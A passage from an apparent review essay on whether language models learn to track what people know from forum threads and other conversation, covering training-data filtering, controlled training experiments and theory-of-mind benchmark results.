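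|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The choice of filter can nearly halve the share of comment sections or raise it by half. The mixture tuned for MMLU contains three times as much question-and-answer text as the original corpus, while the one tuned for HellaSwag contains less. Which pages count as high quality therefore depends on the test the developer has in mind. FineWeb-Edu also reduces pages about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% of the corpus to 1.3%.

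Such a filter might harm a model's understanding of people, and one result seems consistent with this. In models of 1.4 billion parameters, training on FineWeb-Edu raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%, but lowered the score on Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, from 49.9% to 47.9%.

This difference is too small to support the conclusion. The researchers report one model for each filter and give no error bars. If a test has 2,000 questions and two models answer them independently, the gap between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from question sampling alone. Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty. Almazrouei and colleagues trained ten small models on different samples of the same kind of data, and each model's average score over several tests varied across the ten with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.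 Scores on single tests usually vary more.

The other models in the study do not show a clear pattern either. DCLM-fasttext, which increases the share of comments, scored 50.7% on Social IQa, but a mixture of formats with 6.2% comment text, a larger share than in FineWeb-Edu, scored only 47.4%. Also, a Social IQa question about how someone would feel after an argument does not test whether a model can track who has heard what.

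Filtering more clearly worsened the models' predictions of ordinary web text. With FineWeb-Edu, the average loss per token on held-out pages from the original corpus rose from about 2.49 to 2.69, although the filtered model did better on exam-like tests. The average covers every format, so it does not show how much of the increase came from conversations.

### Comments that say "you"

Developers also filter out abusive text. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on forum comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, then used them to delete web page sentences that scored above a threshold. The threshold they chose removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. A much stricter one removed around a third and gave better test scores, but would have left them with too little data.

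Large language models can also flag toxic comments, but recent evidence suggests that they too often flag harmless ones that address someone as "you". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the judgements of seven models with those of crowd workers on comments from news sites. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" or similar word as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

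Some of this could arise because comments containing "you" also tend to be ruder in other ways. To test this, Yue and Vance rewrote the comments in the third person, changing nothing else. In Haiku's original labels, toxicity rose with each step deeper into a thread, while in the crowd's labels it fell slightly. The rewriting removed two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment each reply answered made the problem worse. The bias also varies by model. When Yue and Vance set every model to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag harmless comments with four or more second-person words as harmless comments with none.

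The study is about measuring toxicity, and it did not filter any training data. But if a developer deleted everything that Haiku labeled toxic, the corpus would keep 88% of the harmless comments without a "you" and only 49% of those with four or more. The losses would be greatest deep in threads, where people most often address one another: 61% of the harmless comments six or more replies down contained a second-person word, compared with 23% of those at the top. Many such replies tell the addressee what they have missed or ask what they have tried, so they are unusually good evidence of what one person thinks another knows. This estimate of what filtering would remove does not carry over directly to Dolma, whose classifiers are different and much simpler.

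### Access to forums and posts written by AI

Much conversation is excluded before any filter is applied. Common Crawl does not collect pages that require a login, so it omits a lot of social media, as Stoltz and colleagues point out. In 2023, Almazrouei and colleagues noted that some sites had begun to forbid developers from training on their data, and that licences could be expensive. Some newer corpora are stricter. The Common Pile, released in 2025, contains only public-domain or openly licensed text, so it excludes any forum whose posts are neither.

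The age of the data also matters. Dolma's Reddit posts run from December 2005 to March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, so people wrote nearly all of them without an AI assistant. More recent collections will include posts that assistants wrote, which weaken the link between a text and the beliefs of the person who posted it. If Cal copies Ana's first post into an assistant and pastes the answer into the thread, his advice is a response to that post, although he may have read the whole thread and may have no opinion about kneading.

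Such posts also make it harder to infer what people know from how they write. According to Stoltz and colleagues, generated text tends towards common patterns and varies less than human writing. A novice who posts an assistant's answer can use the word "autolyse" as easily as an expert, so the word is little evidence of whether the novice's next claim will be right. A filter such as DCLM-fasttext may even favour these posts, since it selects text that resembles conversations with GPT-4.

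## Experiments that vary the training data

A corpus can contain thousands of threads like Ana's without a model learning from them to track what each writer knows. Researchers test what a model learns from a kind of text by training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained differently. In the simplest experiments, they invent the writers, so they know exactly what each one believes.

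### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas used an invented encyclopedia to test whether a model can infer an author's beliefs from text alone. Each article is a list of ten statements that its single author believes, such as "cats are mammals", and nothing in it identifies the author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions.

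The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called a hidden state. After training on 10,000 articles, it generated new articles that matched the three types of author in nearly equal shares. Andreas then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal numbers. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the hidden state at the fifth token.

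This is probably close to the best possible result. If each statement is one token, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Such an article looks like the work of someone who believes only the statements in that set, so the best guess is wrong. Because a third of the authors believe everything, even an ideal reader would be wrong in about 2% of cases (1/3 × 1/16).

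The hidden state also affected what the model wrote. When Andreas started the model from the average hidden state for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time. The remaining samples were consistent with an author who believes everything.

All of this text is synthetic, and its authors never talk to one another. Their beliefs are fixed before they start writing, so nobody corrects a mistake or misses a message. The experiment shows that a model can work out which beliefs go together in one writer, which is only part of what it needs to follow the bread thread.

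### Whether one correct belief predicts another

If Ben is right about yeast, a reader may expect him to be right about flour too. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argue that a model can learn to make this kind of inference only if its training text contains groups of writers who tend to be right across many subjects. They use the word "persona" for what the writers in such a group have in common.

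They tested this with arithmetic. Each made-up operator has a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, a writer who uses the true meaning combines 3 and 2 to get 5, and one who uses the false meaning gets 1. Every equation starts with a token that identifies its writer.

In one experiment, a small model saw three writers use all four operators and another four writers use only the first three. The researchers then asked what the model would predict when those four used the last operator. They prepared two versions of the training data:

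- In the version with a truthful persona, two of the three fully observed writers were usually right about every operator and the third was usually wrong.
- In the version without one, each of the three was right about two operators, with little overlap between them.

When the training data contained a truthful persona, the model predicted that a writer who had been right about the first three operators would also be right about the fourth. Without that persona, it predicted that the same writer would be wrong, apparently because the most similar writer in the training data shared two of this writer's correct beliefs but was wrong about the fourth operator. Similarly, a model can extend Ben's expertise from yeast to flour if other people on baking forums who understand one usually understand the other.

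Joshi and colleagues also found that the model computed both possible answers before giving one. A probe could recover the true answer in at least 92% of cases and the false answer in at least 79%, whoever was writing. For the answer to an unrelated operation, the figure was less than 50%. Similarly, a reader of Maxi's story has to keep track of both the cupboard where the chocolate is and the one where Maxi thinks it is.

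The token that identifies each writer makes the task much easier than it would be on a forum where a developer's filters have removed the names. The researchers acknowledge that real models would have to infer the writer from the text. They also fine-tuned Alpaca, an existing assistant model, by training it further on a small set of examples. When the examples were true answers to questions that often attract false ones, the share of its answers to unrelated questions that human judges rated truthful rose from 32% to 58%. Training on ordinary trivia lowered that share. These results fit the persona account, but many of the questions rest on a false assumption, so the model may partly have learned to answer "no".

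### The skill of chess players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on records of real interaction between two people, using 16 million chess games from the website Lichess written as lists of moves. The model learned to predict each game one character at a time, without any information about the rules or the players' ratings.

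Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. From the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) between turns 25 and 35, a probe could tell with 90.5% accuracy whether White was a weak player, rated below 1550, or a strong one, rated above 2050. Training accounted for about 21 percentage points of that accuracy, since the same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained model with random parameters. Even random calculations preserve some information about the moves.

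Karvonen also subtracted the average activations in games by weak players from those in games by strong players, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. In ordinary games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, this raised the model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference lowered it to 11.9%. The gain was much larger in games that started with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. This may be because a model trained to continue games treats a random opening as a sign of poor players and continues in the same style.

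Chess differs from a forum because both players see the whole board. One player may understand the position better, but both have seen every move, whereas someone in the bread thread may not have read every post. The main probe also estimated only White's rating, so this result does not show whether the model keeps separate estimates for the two players.

### Working out who is replying to whom

Experiments with real group conversations have focused on who is replying to whom, which is a simpler question than what each person knows. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training Multi-party Dialogue Models with Latent Discourse Inference*, collected about 17 million Reddit conversations and trained models to infer which earlier message each new one replies to. They did not give the models the correct matches, so the addressee was a latent variable.

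Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, the model takes a guess about the addressee as given and learns to tell the real reply from false ones, including messages taken from later in the same conversation. These are hard to reject because they are on the right topic. In the second step, the model tries each earlier message as the addressee and measures how well the reply fits:

P(reply answers message i) = fit(reply, i) / Σ fit(reply, j)

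The sum runs over all the earlier messages. The improved guesses then become the input to the next round of training. At the start, the researchers assume that everyone is answering the message just before their own, so Cal would be answering Ana's report about the yeast. But advice to knead longer fits her first post better, so a model that has learned which replies fit which messages should link Cal's reply to that post instead.

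The researchers trained another model on the same conversations without inferring addressees, to find out whether the benefit came from that inference or just from more conversation. All the models started from BERT, a 2018 Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, and were then trained on examples for each test.

| Test | BERT alone | With Reddit, no addressee inference | With Reddit and addressee inference |
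|---|---|---|---|
| Finding reply links in Ubuntu chats (F1) | 87.3 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| Finding the links and their types (F1) | 61.1 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| Predicting whether a newcomer on Twitter gets a reply (AUC) | 81.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |

F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a message that received a reply above one that did not. The extra conversation alone improved the scores by less than half a point, and most of the gain came from inferring addressees. A fuller version that infers the links among all the messages at once reached 90.3, 65.0 and 84.1.

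Li and Zhao (2023), in *EM Pre-training for Multi-party Dialogue Response Generation*, found the same pattern in a model that writes replies. They used about 764,000 conversations from chat rooms for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and scored the model's replies by how many short strings of words they shared with the replies people had written. A model fine-tuned to write replies scored 2.11. First training it on the chat logs with the ordinary objective of repairing damaged text raised the score only to 2.13, while inferring whom each message addressed raised it to 2.45.

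In another comparison, Li and Zhao gave the model only the chain of replies leading to the message it had to answer. The score fell from 2.11 to 1.35, so the rest of the conversation evidently contained useful information. Falcon's attention mask discards the same kind of information when it hides the other branches of a thread. People in Ubuntu chat rooms may rely more on what others have just said than people in Reddit threads do, but the result is a reason to doubt that a reply depends only on its own branch.

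Both studies leave open whether ordinary pre-training on threads helps. They started from models that had already learned from general text, and neither compared its method with plain next-token prediction on the same conversations. They also tested reply links and replies, not what the participants believe. Knowing that Cal is answering Ana's first post, for example, gives only a clue to what he has read.

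### Models trained only on dialogue

Another approach is to train a model from scratch on conversation alone. Researchers in the BabyLM programme train small models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) used 10 million words of real conversation between children and their caregivers in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. They kept the speaker labels because earlier projects had often split such conversations into isolated sentences.

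The model became better at recognising a plausible next turn. After an adult's utterance, it preferred the child's real reply to a random one with the same number of words in 64.3% of cases, compared with 58.1% for a baseline model. The researchers excluded replies that repeated the adult's words, so the model could not succeed just by matching vocabulary. Further training on pairs of real and random replies raised the score to 68.4%.

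The model scored 56% on BLiMP, a grammar test that involves choosing between a correct sentence and an incorrect one, compared with 72% for the baseline. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Conversation between parents and toddlers covers few subjects and contains many fragments, so these results may not apply to forums.

The training text also lacks most of what makes a thread informative about what each speaker knows, because the researchers cut the conversations into groups of three turns and the model saw each group separately. If a father leaves the room and comes back ten turns later, no training example contains both events. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes a dataset of whole conversations recorded in the homes of 20 English-speaking families. The dataset has only about 2.8 million tokens, and the smallest family transcript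 has about 1,000, so its researchers also used up to 200 million words of artificial dialogue.

### Stories written to teach beliefs

Researchers who want a model to keep track of what people believe can write text in which beliefs matter. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret. The program updates a record of each character's beliefs after every action, so it can produce questions with reliable answers. A language model then turns some of the plots into more natural prose.

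Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an assistant model from Meta, on 79,700 narrative examples. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a set of simple stories about moved objects, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks. Its accuracy stayed below 1% on FANToM, where people join and leave a conversation. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the cause is length, because FANToM's conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training examples had at most 300.

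They also varied how much of the training data required attention to beliefs. A question requires it if the answer would change when asked about a different character. "Where does Anne think the apple is?" qualifies only if someone else thinks it is somewhere else. They trained five models on the same number of examples, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stories had at least one such question. A high share was crucial for a good score on ToMi.

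When Sclar and colleagues' story-generating program chose actions at random from a small set, at least 78% of the stories contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. They suspect that such differences are also rare in ordinary training text, such as news articles. They did not measure this, and a forum where people ask for help might contain more differences in knowledge than a news article does. But their result suggests that the amount of conversation in a corpus matters less than how often the people in it know different things.

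More recent work casts doubt on what the model learned. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) searched eight datasets for simple rules that give the right answer without reasoning about minds, and found them in ExploreToM, ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM. For example, when a Hi-ToM question asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, a program can ignore Emma and Jack and name the place where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule is right 95% of the time overall, and 99% on questions with three or four levels of belief.

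ExploreToM's largest gains were therefore on two tests that a model can pass by using a shortcut. On OpenToM, which passed the check for shortcuts, the gain was much smaller, from 0.39 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already left ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions out of their training data for *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* because the answers were "highly biased".

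Zhong and colleagues also repeated the transfer from ExploreToM to Hi-ToM with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and got the opposite result. After training on ExploreToM, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62% to about 95% on that dataset but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM, so a near-perfect score on the training dataset did not guarantee improvement on a similar one. The different starting models and training sets may explain why Llama improved and Qwen did not.

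### Rewarding correct answers

In these experiments, fine-tuning mostly means imitating correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes out its own reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right. This method has worked well for mathematics, so Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried it on reasoning about beliefs. They trained seven versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one on each combination of the datasets Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM.

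Each model became much better at the datasets it had trained on, but none improved significantly on OpenToM. The untrained model scored 59.2% on OpenToM, and the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%.

The FANToM results are the most relevant to threads because FANToM consists of conversations. Training raised accuracy on yes-or-no and factual questions about these conversations from 27% to 91.5%. But the model's score fell slightly, from 43.0% to 40.9%, when it had to list everyone who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question. Making these lists requires the same information about who had heard what. If training had taught the model to keep track of what each person knew, it should have been able to list them.

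On Hi-ToM, Sarangi and Salam trained a model on questions with one to three levels of belief and then tested it on four:

| Levels of belief | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 (not in the training data) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

People find questions with more levels harder, and so did the model before training. After training, it did best on the questions with the most levels, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam took this as a sign that it was exploiting patterns in the stories. One likely pattern is the rule that Zhong and colleagues later found, which also works best at three and four levels.

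Their title goes further than the evidence, though, because the problem may lie in the datasets and not in small models or reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on four datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. On OpenToM, accuracy rose from 46% to 89% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with imitation of correct answers. The reinforcement-trained models also improved on datasets they had not trained on. Reinforcement learning had its smallest advantage over imitation on conversation, about 2 points, compared with 6 on narratives and more than 7 on tasks that include video or images. Language models played both speakers in these conversations.

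### Dialogues with a hidden state

In real conversations, no one writes down what the speakers are thinking. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model play a user with a written mental state, which covers goals, concerns, mood and trust in the assistant and changes during the conversation. A second model, called the Oracle, plays the assistant and can read this state. The researchers then fine-tune a third model, the student, to predict the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone.

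Since the student can't see the user's state, its best prediction is an average over all the states that fit the conversation:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(state | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, state)

The sum resembles the one Andreas used for an author's beliefs and desires, but here the hidden state belongs to the person the writer is talking to. If Ben could see into Ana's kitchen, his advice would contain evidence about her yeast that was not in her post. A student that learned to predict his advice would have to predict it as well as it could from her words.

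The training set contained 3,312 dialogue examples and 4,932 questions and answers about the simulated users. Wang and colleagues tested the students on two sets of stories, ToMi and BigToM. On BigToM, a model gets credit only if it is right both when the character sees a change and when the character misses it. On BigToM's questions about beliefs, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 18.5% to 43.3% and Qwen2.5 7B from 31% to 44%, but OLMo 3 7B fell by 8.2 points.

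The researchers also trained Llama on each part of the data separately. Its average score on three belief tests was 40.5% before training, 46.3% after training on dialogues alone, 52.3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 57.1% after training on both. The gain from dialogues alone is some of the best evidence that dialogue can improve performance on belief tests without direct practice at answering such questions. But the comparison lacks dialogues by an assistant that couldn't see the user's state, so the Oracle's extra knowledge may not be the cause. The dialogues are also synthetic and involve only two parties, and the student practises only the assistant's turns, whereas a model in pre-training predicts everyone's.

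### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have pre-trained the same model with and without intact group threads and then tested how well it reasons about other people's beliefs. The studies that used real group conversation tested something else, and those that tested reasoning about beliefs used invented stories or artificial dialogue, usually to fine-tune a finished assistant. The Dolma paper compared models trained on single posts with models trained on full threads, but only on general tests. Saved versions of a model from different points in its training, such as those of OLMo 2, can show when an ability appears but not which text produced it.

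*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) makes the closest proposal, which is to train models on corpora with and without words such as "know" and "believe". This would test whether models learn about minds from the vocabulary people use for them, but not whether they learn from the structure of a conversation, since a reader of the bread thread can see that Ana is mistaken without anyone writing "believe".

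A direct test would train two models on the same posts, one on complete threads with names, times, reply links and short answers, and the other on each post as a separate document. But a difference between them might only show that grouping related posts helps a model learn about the topics discussed. A third model could therefore train on complete threads with the names shuffled among the posts. This would keep the topics and order the same but remove the connection between what a person had read and what that person wrote next. If the model trained with correct names did better on questions about beliefs than the one trained with shuffled names, that connection would be the likely reason. The tests should cover true and false beliefs in both stories and threads, and the researchers should run them on the base models so that post-training cannot account for the result.

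Experiments that vary the training data are expensive but feasible. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained several 3-billion-parameter models on the same 500 billion tokens of documents. For some models, they added short first-person comments on the values at stake to about 10% of the documents, adding only about 0.5% more text. All the models then had the same post-training. Those that saw the comments from the start of pre-training made safer choices in moral dilemmas than those that saw them only near the end.

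The study tested values, not beliefs about other people, but it shows that researchers can trace a difference in behaviour to a small part of the pre-training text. It also suggests that the effect grows with scale. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage of seeing the comments from the start was about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger model. If learning from threads followed the same pattern, an experiment on small models might find little or no effect even if much larger models would benefit.

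## How trained models do on questions about who knows what

Without a controlled comparison of training data, most evidence about what models have learned comes from testing them after training. Test scores can't show which texts led a model to its answers. But if a model trained only on text answers correctly, text can be enough to produce that behaviour.

### Sean's book

Psychologists disagree about how much of a child's understanding of belief comes from hearing language and how much is innate or comes from other experience. Language models are useful for studying this question because they learn almost entirely from language. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the same false-belief stories to people and to GPT-3.

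In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen, and Anna moves the book to the basket while he is away. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen. Sean leaves the room in both versions, so his leaving does not give away the answer. The researchers leave out the last word and compare the probabilities the model gives to "box" and "basket", as Kouwenhoven and colleagues do. Each person read one story and typed the missing word.

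GPT-3 favoured the right location 74.5% of the time, and people chose it 82.7% of the time. The human figure excludes 513 of the 1,156 people recruited, because they failed check questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. With them included, 73.1% of the people who named one of the two locations were right, slightly below GPT-3's score. Trott and colleagues think the excluded people were not paying attention, because three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location.

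OpenAI had also fine-tuned this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, which makes its score weaker evidence of what a model can learn from exposure to language alone. When the models had to produce the missing word themselves, this version scored 73.4%, while a base version of about the same size scored 60.4%.

In a larger study, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best models again scored 74.5%, and this time they included a base model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, so pre-training alone can bring a model to this level. Most of the 41 did much worse. The average score was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

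### Comparing probabilities with people's answers

Accuracy only records which location a model prefers. Trott and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model's probabilities depend on what the character saw, and whether they could account for people's answers. Both tests start from the log odds of the two locations:

log odds = ln P(box) − ln P(basket)

If a model gives "box" a probability of 6% and "basket" 2%, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. The log odds are positive when the model gives the first location a higher probability than the second. They should be positive if Sean missed the move and negative if he watched it.

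To test for sensitivity, the researchers fitted two regressions to each model's log odds. Both accounted for the order in which the story mentions the locations, the wording of the last sentence, and differences between the 12 stories, but only one included whether the character saw the move. Including it clearly improved the fit for 14 of the 41 models (34%) after a correction for multiple tests, so those models' probabilities depended on what the character saw. In all 14, the probabilities shifted in the right direction.

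The comparison with people uses a similar regression, but the thing to predict is now whether a person answers "box":

ln (P(person says box) / P(person says basket)) = a + b × (model's log odds) + c × (character saw the move) + other terms

Adding the term with c improved the fit for all 41 models, which suggests that no model's log odds reflected everything about what Sean saw that affects people's answers. The improvement, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood, ranged from 124 to 195. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

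Trott and colleagues take this as a sign that human reasoning about beliefs may depend on something beyond the statistics of language. The models had plenty of text to learn from. Their earlier paper cites estimates that a ten-year-old has heard 30 to 110 million words, whereas GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion. But the regression adds less to the accuracy scores than it seems to, because both results largely reflect the same gap between models and people. If a model separated the two versions of each story as sharply as people do, the extra term would have little left to explain.

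The gap may also be specific to these models, many of which are small. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. When the researchers added seven larger open models, most with about 70 billion parameters, all seven were sensitive to what the character saw, though the best scored only 73.4%. The 34% figure therefore depends on which models were in the sample. The researchers left out the leading commercial models because the developers disclose too little about how they trained them.

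The open models already matched people in one respect. Both leaned towards the first location when the last sentence said what the character "thinks", and the size of this effect in people was near the middle of the models' range.

### Kailey's coffee

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built *FANToM* to test whether models can follow a conversation as well as a story. It contains 256 group chats in which people leave and come back. An earlier OpenAI model wrote the chats, and crowd workers checked them.

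In one chat, Kailey announces that she is going to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her new dog is a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and asks what they are discussing, but nobody repeats the breed. The researchers then ask several kinds of question about this one fact:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The right answer is that she doesn't know.
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? Linda, David and Sally do.
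- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The answer is the same, but the question now supplies the fact, so the model only has to work out who heard it.
- Does David know? Does Sally? The researchers put both of the preceding questions about each person in turn, for a yes or a no.

All of these questions depend on who was present when Linda spoke, so a model that gets only some of them right is probably not keeping a consistent record of who was there. The strictest score counts a set of questions only if every answer is right. People got 87.5% of the sets right. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 26.6% in June 2023, and the same version got 14.8% in October. A smaller model fine-tuned on other *FANToM* chats got 53.7%.

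This way of scoring makes the models look worse than their individual answers do. With four people in the chat, each set has a multiple-choice question, two lists and eight yes-or-no questions. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each of the 11 correctly, independently of the others, it would complete only 31% of the sets. In June, GPT-4 scored 86% and 90% on the two kinds of yes-or-no question. People had an easier task, because the researchers thought the yes-or-no questions were redundant after the lists and did not ask the volunteers those questions. Even so, someone who had worked out that Kailey missed the news would have no trouble with the eight yes-or-no questions.

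When the models listed who knew something, they more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. Three-year-olds make a similar error when they answer from their own knowledge of where the chocolate is. When told to think step by step, the models made this error less often, but most then left out more of the people who did know.

*FANToM* is easier than the bread thread in one way, because Kailey says when she leaves and when she returns. Zhong and colleagues also found shortcuts in *FANToM*, so a high score would not show whether a model keeps track of what people have heard.

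### A phone call about smoking

Real conversations are messier than the chats a model writes. In *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024) built a test called Common-ToM from four recorded phone calls. Annotators had marked, turn by turn, whether each speaker thought a statement was certainly true, possibly true or certainly false, or had no belief about it, and whether each speaker considered it common ground.

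In one call, speaker A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" B replies, "No. I am smoking." Before the reply, B knows the answer and A has no settled belief about it. Afterwards both know, and each can tell that the other does. Each test question is about a particular moment in the call. One is whether A believes it is certainly not true that B is now not smoking. The correct answer is "no" when A asks about the smoking and "yes" after B replies. Other test questions add one or two layers of belief, such as whether B believes that A believes it.

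GPT-4 answered 63.4% correctly, compared with about 50% for random answers and 80% for people. The human score comes from two graduate students who answered 60 questions, so it has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between GPT-4 and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Some of the difficulty comes from the grammar. The smoking question has two negatives before any mention of what someone thinks, and even the students missed 15% of the questions with a single layer of belief.

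The model's input included the five turns before the moment in question and up to five turns after it. To answer correctly about A's state before the reply, the model had to disregard the reply. A model reading the bread thread has the same problem when asked what Ana believed in her first post.

Soubki and colleagues got better results, 71%, from a system that first estimates each speaker's beliefs at each turn and then applies fixed rules to answer the question. They conclude that models need an explicit record of beliefs. But they had used the same rules to produce the correct answers, which gave their system an advantage over GPT-4.

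### From a speaker's state to the next turn

These tests are two or three years old, and the models tested are older. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on real conversations in which people receive counselling, seek emotional support, or are asked to donate to charity.

In the first part of the test, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses which of four descriptions fits a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, feelings, knowledge or level of trust in the other speaker. In the second part, the model gets a correct description of the speaker's mental state but not the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations actually came next.

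On the counselling dialogues, GPT-5 scored 93% on the first part and 15% on the second. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, scored 97% and 10%. Of the 14 models, only Gemini 3 Pro did well on both, with 98% and 83%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can infer mental states but cannot use them to predict what people will do.

A problem with that reading is that GPT-5 scored below 25%, which is about what a model that couldn't use the description at all should get by guessing among four options. Something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them. People wrote the true continuations, and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones to resemble them closely, so a preference for text that sounds like a model's could explain part of the result. When the researchers took the wrong options from unrelated dialogues, GPT-5's score rose to 95%. Those options are easy to reject by topic, so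 the higher score doesn't show that the model understood the speaker either.

The human results do not help much in judging the models. Untrained crowd workers scored between 24% and 32% on the first part, about the same as guessing. Two experts answered 20 questions from the second part. A professional counsellor got all of them right, and one of the paper's authors got 80%, as did Gemini 3 Pro.

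*DialToM* has a further limit: both people in its conversations hear everything, so nobody is in the position of Cal in the bread thread. It also tests choosing a likely next turn, which is a different skill from adapting to a partner in a live exchange.

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026 in favour of a newer version, and other developers have replaced their models too. These scores therefore come from an earlier generation than the leading models of late 2026.

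### What Mary believes and what the user believes

In all of these tests, the model answers questions about people other than the user. Assistants do worse when the mistaken person is the user. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) told models that someone held a false belief, then asked whether that person held it. The models confirmed 80.7% of the beliefs when they belonged to a third person, but only 54.4% when the user stated them with "I believe".

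The team later extended the work to 24 models. The press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a user's true one. For other people's beliefs, accuracy fell by 1.6% when the belief was false. In older models, the drops were 38.6% and 15.5% respectively. Newer models are therefore much better at reporting other people's false beliefs, but only slightly better at reporting the user's.

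In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in which he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth. Zou says that models trained to reason before answering show similar inconsistencies.

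Learning from other people's conversations could produce such a gap. When someone states a false belief in a thread, the next person often corrects it. If Ana writes that she believes her yeast lasts for ten years, a reply is much more likely to tell her it doesn't than to confirm that she believes it. Statements about what a third person believes tend to appear in stories, gossip and news reports, where the writer goes on to say what that person thinks or does. A model that had learned both patterns would correct the user's false belief but describe Mary's. It would also have had no practice at being addressed, because the conversations in its pre-training data were between other people.

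Post-training is another possible explanation. Developers reward assistants for giving accurate information, which could teach a model to correct a user's mistake whatever the question was. Both influences may contribute, and scores from finished assistants can't separate them, but researchers could compare base models with the assistants made from them. They could also show an assistant a conversation in which Ana tells Ben "I believe my yeast is good", and then ask what Ana believes. If the assistant answered correctly, its errors with users would likely come from being addressed directly rather than from the words "I believe".

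The gap also doesn't prove that a model fails to register what the user believes. Calling the 10% figure a myth is a sensible response to someone who believes it, so the model may have kept track of Zou's belief even though it didn't answer his question.

### Popcorn in a transparent bag

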